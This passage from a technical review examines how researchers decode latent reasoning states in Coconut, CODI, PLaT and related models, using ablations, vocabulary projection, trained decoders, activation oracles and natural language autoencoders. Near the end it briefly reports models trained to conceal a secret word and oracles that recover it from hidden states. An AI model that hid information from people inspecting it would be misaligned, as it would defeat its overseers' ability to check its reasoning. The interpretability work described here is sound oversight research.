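| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1 / 53.6 / 33.7 | 96.8 / 94.8 / 96.4 |

On ProsQA, the 22-point advantage over direct answering disappears. Coconut scores the same in both modes, and CODI's scores differ by at most 0.4 points. The gap is just as small on PrOntoQA. The training makes the model better at these problems, but the latent steps add almost nothing when it answers.

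A control in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* supports the same conclusion. It follows Coconut's training schedule but uses fixed, learned vectors in place of the latent states, so the model never feeds its own hidden states back in. This model scored 95.4% on ProsQA and 95.6% after those vectors were removed, compared with 98.0% for Coconut.

The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. Written reasoning scores highest in every case, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. Latent reasoning scores clearly higher than direct answering only for CODI with GPT-2, by 5.9 points. For CODI with Llama it scores 2.4 points lower, but Cywinski and colleagues found a gain of almost 5 points in the same comparison, so effects of this size may vary between training runs.

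Two results for Coconut with GPT-2 seem to conflict. The ordinary version lost 26 points when average vectors replaced its latent states, but latent states add nothing in the three-mode version. This is probably because the two versions are different models. Practice in answering directly may teach a model to do without latent states, and the three-mode version is also much weaker in latent mode, scoring 22.1% against the ordinary version's 33.1%. Comparing the modes is therefore good evidence of what the training contributes, but it can't replace a removal test on the model researchers want to decode.

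### Breadth-first search on ProsQA

If Coconut gives the same answers on ProsQA without latent states, its accuracy can't depend on the breadth-first search that Hao and colleagues saw in those states. Dilgren and Wiegreffe believe Hao and colleagues would also have found the latent states unnecessary if they had forced a final answer instead of letting Coconut continue in words. They add that the category with the highest probability after the first latent state is usually the model's final answer.

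Defenders of the search interpretation can reply that the model searches while it reads the prompt. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept this possibility, writing that Coconut either searches during ordinary processing or doesn't search at all. Coconut's first latent state comes from the end of the prompt, so it could well contain traces of that search. The theorem on reachability without reasoning steps doesn't settle whether GPT-2 Small could search this way with its 12 layers, since it guarantees a solution only for deeper models and doesn't rule one out for shallower models.

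A model might finish searching before its first latent step, but then the latent steps would not explain the search. The model would get no benefit from passing vectors between steps, and a direct-answer model could do the same search. Researchers would have to look for the competing paths in the middle-layer hidden states at the question's token positions, not in the later latent states.

The model may also solve the problems without searching. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a simple rule solves every PrOntoQA problem: from the current category, always move to the one with the most categories below it. In the example with Max, who is both a vumpus and a lorpus, the prompt lists two links from "vumpus" and one from "lorpus", so the rule picks "vumpus". Repeating the rule from there leads to the answer. A model could follow this rule by counting how often each name appears, so a high score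 on PrOntoQA is poor evidence of search, whether in latent states or in the prompt.

### What a removal test can miss

An unchanged answer doesn't show that the latent states had no influence when present. The model may fall back on a second route to the same answer, as in the five-node example, where D stayed reachable through B. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* tested this by running a model on a question with a different answer and then restoring hidden states from the original run. On ProsQA, restoring the states at the prompt positions largely brought back the original output, while restoring those at the latent positions brought back none of it. For these models, at least, a hidden second route through the latent states seems unlikely. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent positions together worked best for both Coconut and CODI.

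Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Coconut models the latent states from other questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 3 8B's accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%, but 17.9% of its answers changed. Swapping written reasoning changed 52.8% of the answers and cut accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. The models had learned latent reasoning on PrOntoQA, where they hardly need it, so it isn't very surprising that their MMLU answers depend only weakly on the latent states.

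Removing the latent states can even improve accuracy. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* includes a version of Coconut that was trained on its stages in a partly random order. Without latent states, its arithmetic score rose from 30.8% to 39.1%. The latent states clearly affected the answers, but mostly for the worse. Alternatively, the model may have kept training on the stage with fully written solutions and gone back to writing out its steps. Its score without latent states is close to the written-reasoning model's 41.9%.

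A result for all six states together is weak evidence about any one of them. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) swapped single states between pairs of prompts in a short sequence task. Swapping the first latent state produced the other prompt's answer in 80.1% of cases, while swapping the fifth did so in 0.5%. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also found that the early vectors mattered most. A decoder applied to the fifth state in the sequence task might still produce a sensible equation, even though the answer would hardly depend on that state.

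### Choosing what to decode

A model and dataset are worth decoding if replacing the latent states with averages changes many answers and clearly lowers accuracy. The test must use the same trained model that the decoder will read, and it should count changes on individual problems as well as the overall score. Within that dataset, the best candidates are problems whose answers change and positions where changing a single state affects the answer. Coconut and CODI with GPT-2 on GSM8K-Aug both qualify, as does CODI with Llama. Dilgren and Wiegreffe limit their own decoding to arithmetic for this reason. Coconut with Llama is doubtful. Wide two-layer models trained from scratch on ProsQA are promising but still need to be tested with average states. Fine-tuned models on ProsQA or PrOntoQA fail.

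## Reading equations through the model's own vocabulary

The simplest way to read a latent state is vocabulary projection, which scores each token in the model's vocabulary against the state and takes the highest-scoring tokens as the readout. It needs no trained decoder. Researchers have used it mostly on Coconut and CODI for arithmetic problems, where the answers depend on the latent states.

### Scoring a latent state against the vocabulary

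The method, also called the logit lens, takes a hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ from layer $\ell$ and computes

$$\tilde{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(W \, \mathrm{LN}(h^{(\ell)}))$$

Here $W$ is again the output matrix, and LN is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector before $W$ multiplies it. Coconut's latent states have already gone through this normalisation, so $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$ is enough for them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept the ten highest-ranked tokens at each position. In three of their four arithmetic models, those ten tokens held at least 90% of the probability for the median problem. In CODI with Llama, it took the top 5,000 tokens to reach the same share.

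In principle, the method can show two candidates at once. If a state were the sum of one vector that decodes to "180" and another that decodes to "40", both tokens would score highly, because multiplying by $W$ adds the scores each vector would produce alone. The softmax then exaggerates the difference between them. A token that scores 3 lower than another gets about a twentieth of the other's probability, so ranks are more useful than probabilities for spotting a weaker candidate.

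Decoding latent states this way assumes that they occupy the same space as the output vocabulary. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names this assumption as the main limitation. It is reasonable for Coconut, which first trains on written solutions, where the final hidden state at each position has to predict a word. But the training loss doesn't cover the latent positions, and Hao and colleagues did not intend the latent states to map back to language. The assumption is also reasonable for CODI, which acts as its own teacher and uses the same parameters to write out solutions throughout training. A model that learned latent reasoning without any written solutions could well use directions that don't correspond to any word.

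The method also reads only one token at a time, so it misses numbers that the tokenizer splits into pieces. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite the top token and that information the model relies on may not rank highly.

### The crossword and sudoku problem

The method works well on one problem from Dilgren and Wiegreffe. Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, and the task is to find her total time. The dataset's reference solution, called the gold trace, is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70.

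Coconut with GPT-2 answers 70. The table shows which numbers from the solution appear at each latent position, based on the tokens at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 10. It has seven readings for six latent states because Dilgren and Wiegreffe also projected the output at the last latent position, which the model doesn't feed back in.

| Reading | Top token | Numbers from the solution (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | answer marker | 3 (2), 10 (3), 30 (10) |
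| 2 | 30 | 30 (1) |
| 3 | end-of-text marker | none |
| 4 | answer marker | 5 (2), 8 (3) |
| 5 | 40 | 40 (1) |
| 6 | answer marker | 30 (2) |
| 7 | 70 | 70 (1 and 2) |

The operands 3 and 10 appear just before their product, and 5 and 8 just before theirs. The earlier result, 30, then reappears right before the final sum. There are no multiplication signs. The word "plus" appears at rank 10 in the third reading, but well before the addition step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that operators are rarely visible in these models, so they searched only for numbers.

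### Searching backwards for a known solution

Hao and colleagues had shown something similar for one latent state in one problem. To check more than a thousand problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a backtracking search, which looks for a known solution in the projections:

1. Turn the solution into a graph with arrows from the operands of each step to its result.
2. Check that the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. If it isn't, stop.
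3. Make a list of numbers to find, starting with the operands of the last step.
4. Go through the latent positions from last to first. When a listed number is among the top ten tokens, record its position and replace it on the list with its own operands, which must then appear at earlier positions.
5. Count the solution as found if every step has a place.
6. Repeat this for the other valid solutions, then return the original one if the search found it, or otherwise the best match among the alternatives.

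A looser version counts a number as found if it appears in the question, even if no latent state shows it.

The search found the original gold trace in 54% of the problems that Coconut with GPT-2 answered correctly. This rose to 65% when other valid solutions counted, and to 93% when operands could also come from the question. For Coconut with Llama and both CODI models, the search found a valid solution in 65% to 71% of correctly answered problems when operands could come from the question, but in only 8% to 17% when they could not. These three models mostly show intermediate results, not the operands that produced them.

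The looser version is easy to pass on short problems. When the model answers a two-step problem correctly, the final answer is present by definition and the operands may all come from the question, so the search only has to find one intermediate number. Coconut with GPT-2 passed on 99% of two-step problems and 38% of five-step problems, while CODI with GPT-2 fell from 85% to 20%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the models' limited capacity for longer solutions, but part of it may come from having more numbers to find.

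They checked whether ten tokens per position would match almost anything by searching, for each problem, for five solutions of the same length from other problems. At least one of the five turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, even with numbers from the question, so random matching can't explain the main result. The test is still fairly easy to pass, because a solution to a different problem usually involves different numbers. A harder test would use wrong solutions built from the numbers in the same question.

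The search also found a valid solution in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. It could not have succeeded on many more, because the correct answer reached the top ten in only 46.5% to 56.0% of those problems.

The search can fail even when the model's method is readable. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The gold trace adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds Rani's 46. Coconut's states contain 36 and 46 but not 76, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe infer that it added all three numbers in one step. In another problem, the gold trace writes 30% as 30/100, but the model seems to store just "30", so the search doesn't find the 100.

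### Forward chaining with edited questions

Backtracking requires a solution to look for, which is a problem when the model has made a mistake or used an unlisted method. Forward chaining, the second method from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, builds the solution from the projections. At each latent position, it assumes that the highest-ranked integer is the result of a step. It then tries every combination of two or three available numbers with the four arithmetic operations and keeps those that produce that integer. The available numbers are the ones in the question, the top integers from earlier positions, and the top ten tokens from the previous position (two positions back for CODI).

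Several calculations usually fit a decoded number, so the method involves editing the question to choose between them. One problem says that Ali has won 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. At the third position, CODI with Llama shows 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10.

| Edit | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Decoded number |
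|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 fits all three. The method next finds 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth position and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer, then works backwards from 390 to assemble the solution.

The decoded numbers must be single tokens, and each must be distinct so that it's clear which one to edit. These requirements left 460 of the 1,319 test problems. For Coconut with GPT-2, the method found and verified a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three edits, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower. With Llama as the base model, Coconut's rate fell by up to 49 points, while CODI's changed by no more than 8.

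The 67% is the most informative of these figures, because the wrong calculation in Ali's problem would have passed the loosest test. The strictest test may reject some genuine steps, since a model can make an arithmetic mistake on the edited question. For example, when the 5 in Ali's problem became 6, CODI correctly showed 16 at the third position but then answered 400 instead of 380.

In the same problem, 39 is already the top integer at the second position, before 17 appears, and it becomes 41 when Ali has 23 medals. The model may have computed the sum while reading the question, in which case the order of the readings isn't the order of the computation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the model uses the solutions they recover. Editing the question shows that a decoded number depends on a particular operand, but the answer might depend on that operand without depending on the decoded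 number.

### Which latent vectors CODI needs

Cywinski and colleagues also changed the latent vectors. They wrote 20 templates for three-step word problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10 to make 1,000 prompts for CODI with Llama. In one prompt, a team has 3 members, recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, 8 + 16 = 24. Projection shows 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. These intermediate values had high probabilities across the prompts, even when the model's final answer was wrong. The final answer doesn't appear, because CODI's training solutions leave out the last step.

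They then replaced single vectors with averages from other prompts. If those prompts had the same intermediate values, accuracy didn't change. If the values were different, accuracy dropped noticeably, but only at the third and fifth vectors. Putting a different second value into the fifth vector made the model give the matching new answer much more often than a random vector did, though still not very often.

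Another test averaged the model's activations over 50 versions of each question template to blur the numbers in the question. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, against a baseline of 55%. Vectors from other prompts with the same intermediate values worked just as well, while vectors from prompts with different values had no effect.

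The team problem has a second solution, which counts each of the 8 members as a group of 3, giving 8 × 3 = 24. Averaging over prompts that share 8 and 16 also preserves the 3, which depends on how many people each member recruits, so this template couldn't separate the two solutions. In general, though, averaging would blur any candidate solution whose numbers vary among the prompts. Accuracy stayed the same, so the model probably didn't need such a solution. The templates all have a fixed structure with two intermediate values, so they leave less room for alternative solutions than ordinary GSM8K problems do.

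### A task with only one order of steps

Liang and Pan, in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task that removes the alternatives altogether. The model receives a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and updates a running value:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With inputs 3, 7 and 4, the values are 3, then 3 × 7 + 1 = 22, then 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, and finally 89 − 50 = 39. The reference solution has to produce 22 before 39, so this is a good test of whether projection can find a number that the model must have computed.

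In a three-layer CODI model trained from scratch, the intermediate value was readable at all six latent positions with two updates, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. With three updates, both intermediate values usually appeared. With four or more, only the last one or two did, and giving the model up to 20 latent states didn't reliably reveal more.

Their explanation is that the model can often ignore the early numbers. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), so most of the information about the earlier value is lost. In general, if an input $x$ and the modulus $m$ have greatest common divisor $d$, the update sends $d$ different values to each result. Only 20 of the inputs from 1 to 49 share no factor with 50, so on average only about 0.7 updates follow the last one that loses information. With a prime modulus, every update is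 reversible and the whole history matters. CODI's accuracy on sequences of up to 32 numbers was below 9% in that case, compared with 44% for modulus 50, and the intermediate values were no longer readable.

A missing number can therefore mean either that the model found a shorter way to the answer or that it failed to solve the problem, so it is risky to conclude from a projection that a second strategy is absent.

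A readable number can be just as misleading. The intermediate value was visible at all six positions, but swapping in the fifth state from another prompt almost never produced that prompt's answer. Liang and Pan also blocked the answer position from attending to the latent positions and the markers around them, which cut accuracy to 3.8%. Leaving only the second latent position open raised accuracy to 97%, while leaving only the sixth open raised it to 28%. This suggests that some of the later copies were usable but largely redundant.

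The readable numbers also seem to come from training on written solutions. When Liang and Pan removed only the distillation loss, the late intermediate values stayed readable, but those values disappeared when they also removed the loss on the teacher's written steps. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports that, on arithmetic word problems, a control model with fixed vectors in place of latent states showed intermediate results more often overall than CODI did. A GPT-2 trained only on written solutions showed a similar alternating pattern of readable and unreadable positions, while a GPT-2 not trained on the task showed almost nothing. Readable equations are therefore not specific to models that pass vectors from one step to the next.

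### Looking for two solutions in the same projections

Suppose a latent state in the company problem had 180 at rank 1 and 40 at rank 2. We would expect this if the state contained both strategies, but neither search would identify both. Forward chaining would treat 180 as the result and use 40 only as a possible operand, and it stops at the first calculation that passes the test.

The backtracking search comes closer to testing for several solutions at once, because it stores the best match for every valid solution, but it then returns only one of them. The rise from 54% to 65% therefore measures how often an alternative appeared when the original didn't, not how often both were present. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could count the cases with both from the same search. That count would be hard to interpret, because the alternatives in their dataset have the same number of steps as the original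 and may share many of its numbers. The percentage-first solution to the company problem wouldn't be among those alternatives, because it has three steps and the original has four.

In the clearest published case of a right and a wrong solution appearing together, Bailey receives 5 dollars a week for 8 weeks and ends up with 100, and the problem asks how much she started with. The gold trace computes 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut with GPT-2 answers 140, apparently because it adds the 40 instead of subtracting it. The search still finds the correct solution, with 40 as the top token in the second reading and 60 at rank 6 at the answer position.

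Finding two numbers in a top-ten list is weak evidence that one latent state holds two strategies. Both solutions share the 40 and differ only in the last operation, which projection doesn't show. Among the ranks that Dilgren and Wiegreffe print, 60 appears only after the latent phase has ended, when a low-ranked alternative may reflect only ordinary uncertainty about the answer. The tokens ranked between 140 and 60 include 540, 1440 and 340, which look like variations on 140 rather than results of other calculations. Carmen's problem shows the same pattern, where 20 and 300 rank below the correct 30, and 74 ranks below the correct 70.

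*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* measured how often a single latent step showed at least two different intermediate results. The rate was low in every model, including Coconut, which counts against the idea that Coconut's states in arithmetic resemble the search frontier that Hao and colleagues described for ProsQA. But the comparison used the annotated steps of the reference solution, so it could miss a second strategy with different intermediate results. It would also count two results from the same solution as a superposition.

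Edited questions could provide a better test if researchers applied them to every highly ranked number, not just the top integer. In the company problem, two edits would show which strategy a decoded 60 belongs to:

| Quantity | Original | 500 employees instead of 600 | 20% promoted instead of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People promoted | 180 | 150 | 120 |
| People with a bonus | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Percentage with either | 40 | 40 | 30 |
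| Percentage with neither | 60 | 60 | 70 |

A state that contained both strategies should show numbers from the first two rows and the last two, and each number should change as its row predicts. A number that only resembles the top token would be unlikely to change as its row predicts after both edits. The test would work only if the model kept the same strategies after each edit and every quantity were a single token that ranked high enough to see. A trained decoder avoids the single-token limit by writing whole equations, but it could do some of the arithmetic itself.

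## Training a decoder to turn states into text

A trained decoder can write "600 × 30/100 = 180" from a latent state, so it is much easier to see which strategy a number belongs to than with vocabulary projection. But the decoder is itself a language model, and its output depends on what its training rewarded. PLaT is the natural main example because its first published results describe latent states that "encode a superposition of strategies", and the evidence for that claim is decoded text.

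### How PLaT computes and decodes its states

Wang, Peng and Liu describe PLaT (Planning with Latent Thoughts) in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*. It has a Planner, which computes latent states, and a Decoder, which turns them into text. The paper exists in two versions that differ in important details. The version from February 2026 uses GPT-2 Small and gives each equation in a solution one or two latent vectors. It works like this:

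1. GPT-2 reads the question and a special token. A linear layer turns the hidden state at that token into the first latent vector, which has 2,048 numbers.
2. The Planner, which is GPT-2 with two extra layers on top, reads the question and all the latent vectors so far, and another linear layer turns its output into the next vector.
3. A running average blends each new vector with the earlier ones.
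4. The Decoder receives only the averaged vector and a start token, and writes one equation.
5. When the Decoder's first token is the marker that opens the answer, the Planner stops and the Decoder writes the answer.

A single linear layer computes the 2,048 numbers from the 768 in GPT-2's hidden state, so the larger vector can't hold any information that the hidden state doesn't.

The running average in step 3 is

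$$a_k = \alpha s_k + (1-\alpha)\, a_{k-1}$$

where $s_k$ is the Planner's vector for step $k$ and $a_k$ is what the Decoder receives. With two vectors per equation, each has its own average and $\alpha$ is 0.5. By the third equation, the Decoder's input is therefore half $s_3$, a quarter $s_2$ and a quarter $s_1$. In the company problem, the second averaged state would contain as much of the first step as of the second. A decoder could find both 180 and 60 in it, although both belong to the same strategy. The Planner itself continues from the vectors before averaging, so the Decoder isn't reading exactly what the Planner passes on.

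The decoded text never goes back into the Planner. For intermediate steps, the Decoder normally produces just one token, to check whether the answer has started, and discards it. That token affects only how many vectors the Planner computes, so researchers can decode the whole equation without changing any later vector. With one vector per equation, Wang and colleagues measured 153 milliseconds per question, compared with 350 for written reasoning and 101 for Coconut.

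This design also partly settles whether the answer depends on the latent states. Coconut can attend to the question while it generates its answer, so it may not need its latent states. PLaT's Decoder never receives the question, so the answer has to come from the last averaged state. It's less clear how much the earlier states matter, because the Planner has access to the question at every step and might compute the last averaged state largely from the question.

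### Training on one reference solution

Wang and colleagues train the Planner and the Decoder together on GSM8K-Aug. If $y_{k,j}$ is the $j$-th token of step $k$ in the reference solution and $S_k$ is the averaged state for that step, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{T} \sum_{j} \log P(y_{k,j} \mid S_k,\, y_{k,<j})$$

The last of the $T$ steps is the answer. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, which is low when the Decoder gives a high probability to each reference token, given the state and the earlier tokens of the same step. Training also adds a little random noise to the averaged states, so that the Decoder learns to handle nearby vectors as well as exact ones.

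In the February version, the Planner and the Decoder share GPT-2's parameters, and training starts from a model that has already learned to write out full solutions. The Decoder could therefore do some arithmetic before it received any latent states.

The loss compares the Decoder's text with a single reference solution, so the Decoder is never trained to produce two strategies from one state. If the reference starts with 600 × 30/100, the loss penalizes any probability the Decoder gives to 30 + 10, even though the second strategy is equally valid.

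Training on one reference solution per problem can still produce a Decoder that writes both strategies. Suppose that 60 of 100 similar training problems have a reference that counts employees first, the other 40 have one that adds percentages first, and nothing in the question predicts which. The Decoder minimizes its average loss by giving the two openings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for a loss of 0.67 nats per problem at that choice. Giving 0.99 to the more common opening would raise that loss to 1.85 nats. Sampling from the trained Decoder would then produce both strategies in the proportions of the training data.

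The loss would be the same whether the state contained 180 and 40 or only the facts of the problem, as long as the Decoder was equally good at writing the equations in both cases.

### What sampling the Decoder can produce

Like Coconut and CODI, the Planner doesn't sample while it reasons, so all the variety in the readouts of a given state comes from sampling the Decoder. And because the Decoder sees neither the question nor its own earlier equations, the readouts of different steps are independent once the states are fixed:

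$$P(y_1, \ldots, y_T \mid S_1, \ldots, S_T) = \prod_{k=1}^{T} P(y_k \mid S_k)$$

This limits what PLaT can show about whole strategies. Suppose that, at each of the first three states in the company problem, the Decoder gives the employee strategy's equation a probability of 0.6 and the percentage strategy's equation 0.4. The chance that all three sampled equations belong to the same strategy is

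$$0.6^3 + 0.4^3 = 0.28$$

The other 72% of samples would mix the two strategies, for example by following "600 × 30/100 = 180" with "100 − 40 = 60". A model that writes out its reasoning avoids this because its second equation can depend on its first. PLaT's samples can be consistent throughout only if the Decoder strongly favours the same strategy at every state, which leaves little variety. So PLaT's readouts can suggest that a state is compatible with two next steps, but they can't show two complete strategies running side by side.

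Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the February version with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They froze the Planner and trained only the Decoder. It sampled eight texts from the same states and received a reward of 0.2 for an equation, another 0.2 if the equation was arithmetically correct, and 1.0 for a correct final answer. The Decoder could earn these rewards with strategies that differed from the reference. Accuracy with greedy decoding rose by about a point on GSM8K, but Pass@128 fell. The frozen Planner still produced the same states, so the amount of variety in the readouts can't depend on the states alone.

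### The later revision of PLaT

The later revision gives the Decoder its own parameters and adds experiments with a Llama model of about a billion parameters. It also divides each reference solution into blocks of eight tokens, rather than at the end of each equation, and each latent vector corresponds to one block.

For the Llama model, the table gives the accuracy of single sampled answers on GSM8K for different segment lengths:

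| Text per latent vector | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 14.0 |
| 5 tokens | 34.7 |
| 8 tokens | 36.2 |
| 16 tokens | 37.5 |
| 32 tokens | 32.8 |
| One whole step | 37.9 |

Eight-token segments perform about as well as whole steps, but they make strategies harder to identify because a segment can begin or end in the middle of an equation. In the company problem, a segment that ends in "= 60" could belong to either strategy, and the missing operands might be in the previous segment. Reading the previous segment doesn't fully resolve the ambiguity, because the Decoder sampled it separately.

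The revision also tests giving the Decoder more input. Access to the earlier latent vectors raised accuracy from 36.2% to 38.5%, but adding the question as well lowered it to 31.6%. This drop is surprising because the question contains everything needed to solve the problem. The reason may be that a Decoder given the question can lower its loss without relying on the latent vectors, so training does less to make them informative. If so, hiding the question helps the Planner learn, in addition to making the readouts easier to interpret.

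The revision is more cautious, stating that locally valid readouts don't establish that a whole chain is consistent or that the text is faithful to the Planner's computation.

### SIM-CoT's decoder for Coconut and CODI

A similar decoder can be added to existing latent reasoning methods. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that giving Coconut more latent states generally improved its accuracy up to four states, but accuracy collapsed to 12.5% with five. In the failed model, the states had become nearly identical, and vocabulary projection showed mostly numbers and almost no operators. They concluded that the model needed a training signal for each step. But missing operators are probably not a reliable sign of failure, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found operators even in models that worked.

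SIM-CoT adds a second language model with the same architecture as the first. It receives one latent state $z_k$ and learns to write the matching step of the reference solution, without seeing the question or the other states. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_{\text{step}} \sum_{k} \sum_{j} \log p(y_{k,j} \mid z_k,\, y_{k,<j}) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{lm}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

where the two $\lambda$ weights set the balance between the terms. The first term has the same form as PLaT's loss. The second trains the original model to answer from the question and all its latent states, as Coconut normally does. After training, the model answers without the decoder, which researchers can keep for reading the states.

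On GSM8K-Aug, this raised Coconut's accuracy with GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% from written reasoning. The gains for CODI were smaller, from 42.0% to 42.6% with GPT-2 and from 52.7% to 56.1% with Llama 3.2 1B. For the Llama model, decoders with 3 or 8 billion parameters gave slightly lower accuracy than a 1B decoder.

These gains are possible because the loss also changes the latent states. Its gradients pass through the decoder and the states into the model that computed them. SIM-CoT's readouts therefore come from a model trained to produce readable states, unlike a decoder's readouts of ordinary Coconut.

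SIM-CoT's supervision also makes it a poor place to look for several strategies. Each state has one target, a step in a particular solution, and the loss rises whenever the decoder assigns probability to a different step. Training should therefore push the states towards a single strategy wherever the model can predict the reference solution. A second strategy could survive in a part of the state that the decoder doesn't use, but then it wouldn't appear in the decoded text. Wei and colleagues argue that their supervision preserves the diversity of reasoning paths, but their evidence is better accuracy on other arithmetic datasets, which doesn't measure diversity. If their decoder finds only one strategy in each state, that would be weak evidence about models trained without the decoder.

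### Asking questions about a hidden state

Other decoders read the hidden states of an ordinary language model that has already been trained. They can't make the states more readable, so a successful readout is better evidence about the model as it is.

The first decoders of this kind, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) and SelfIE (Chen and colleagues, 2024), needed no training. They insert a hidden state into a prompt template in place of a token, let a language model continue the text, and treat the continuation as an interpretation of the state. No training target favours naming one strategy over several, but the model also hasn't been trained to report everything a state contains. If the continuation mentions only 180, the model may simply have started with that number, even if the state contains more.

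LatentQA (Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains the decoder to take a set of hidden states and a plain-language question and produce the correct answer. Pan and colleagues collected the states from synthetic conversations in which the model had an instruction, such as to adopt a certain personality, so that they would know the correct answers. For example, the decoder might receive the question "What is the assistant's tone?" and learn to reply "Formal and professional."

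Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a copy of the language model with a small set of trained changes. Its prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder for each hidden state and a question. At each placeholder, the method adds the hidden state $v$ to the oracle's own vector $h$, after scaling $v$ to the same length:

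$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling keeps the direction of $v$ and discards its length. If $v$ is a sum of two candidates, the scaled vector contains both in the same proportions.

The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a model's instructions, from the LatentQA data
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it is positive or whether a statement is true
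- predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the tokens whose states it receives

The last task needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any text. But each example has only one target, the passage that appeared in the text. As with PLaT, an oracle could learn to spread probability over several continuations because the text is hard to predict.

The best evidence that oracles read something from the states comes from a test by Karvonen and colleagues on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best of the other interpretability methods. The word didn't appear in the prompts, and the oracle had never trained on states from these models, so the information must have come from the hidden states. An oracle can therefore sometimes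 recover information that isn't in the prompt.

For the company problem, we could give an oracle a latent state and ask separately, "Is the model working out how many people were promoted?" and "Is the model adding the percentages?" Two positive answers would count as evidence for both strategies, provided the oracle also answered no when asked about a calculation that doesn't fit the problem, such as 600 ÷ 30. This is an advantage over PLaT, since the answers don't compete with each other. But the oracle wasn't trained on rival solutions, and a question can suggest its own answer. An oracle might also reconstruct the surrounding text from the state and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says this confound makes these decoders hard to evaluate. The paper also criticises the LatentQA data and the token-prediction task. Its changes include a better set of conversations,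 states from several layers and positions, and training on text that the model itself wrote.

### Training the text to reconstruct the state

The trained decoders described so far all need someone to supply the right text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead tests whether a second network can rebuild the hidden state from the decoder's description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to the company's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares NLAs with sparse autoencoders, which break a state down into vectors from a learned dictionary that someone has to label afterwards. An NLA represents the state as an English description instead.

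The verbalizer receives a single hidden state $h$ and writes a description $z$ of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs a vector. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. They train together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same state and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a closer reconstruction. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, used eight descriptions per state for an NLA that reads layer 24 of Qwen3-8B.

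This loss does not require the text to be readable English. In some early runs without suitable preparation, the text ended up garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both networks on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each state. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far in its use of language. The summaries describe the text, not the model's computation, so any description of rival calculations has to emerge later, when the networks train on reconstruction.

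Reconstruction has one clear advantage for finding several strategies. For vectors of length 1, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the reward as

$$r = -2\,\bigl(1 - \cos(h, \mathrm{AR}(z))\bigr)$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a state is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions, one for 180 and one for 40. If the description mentions only 180 and the reconstructor returns only that direction, the cosine is 0.71 and the reward is −0.59. A description that mentions both can reach the maximum of 0. An NLA can therefore earn more by naming both candidates in the same text, whereas a decoder trained on one reference solution is penalised for doing so.

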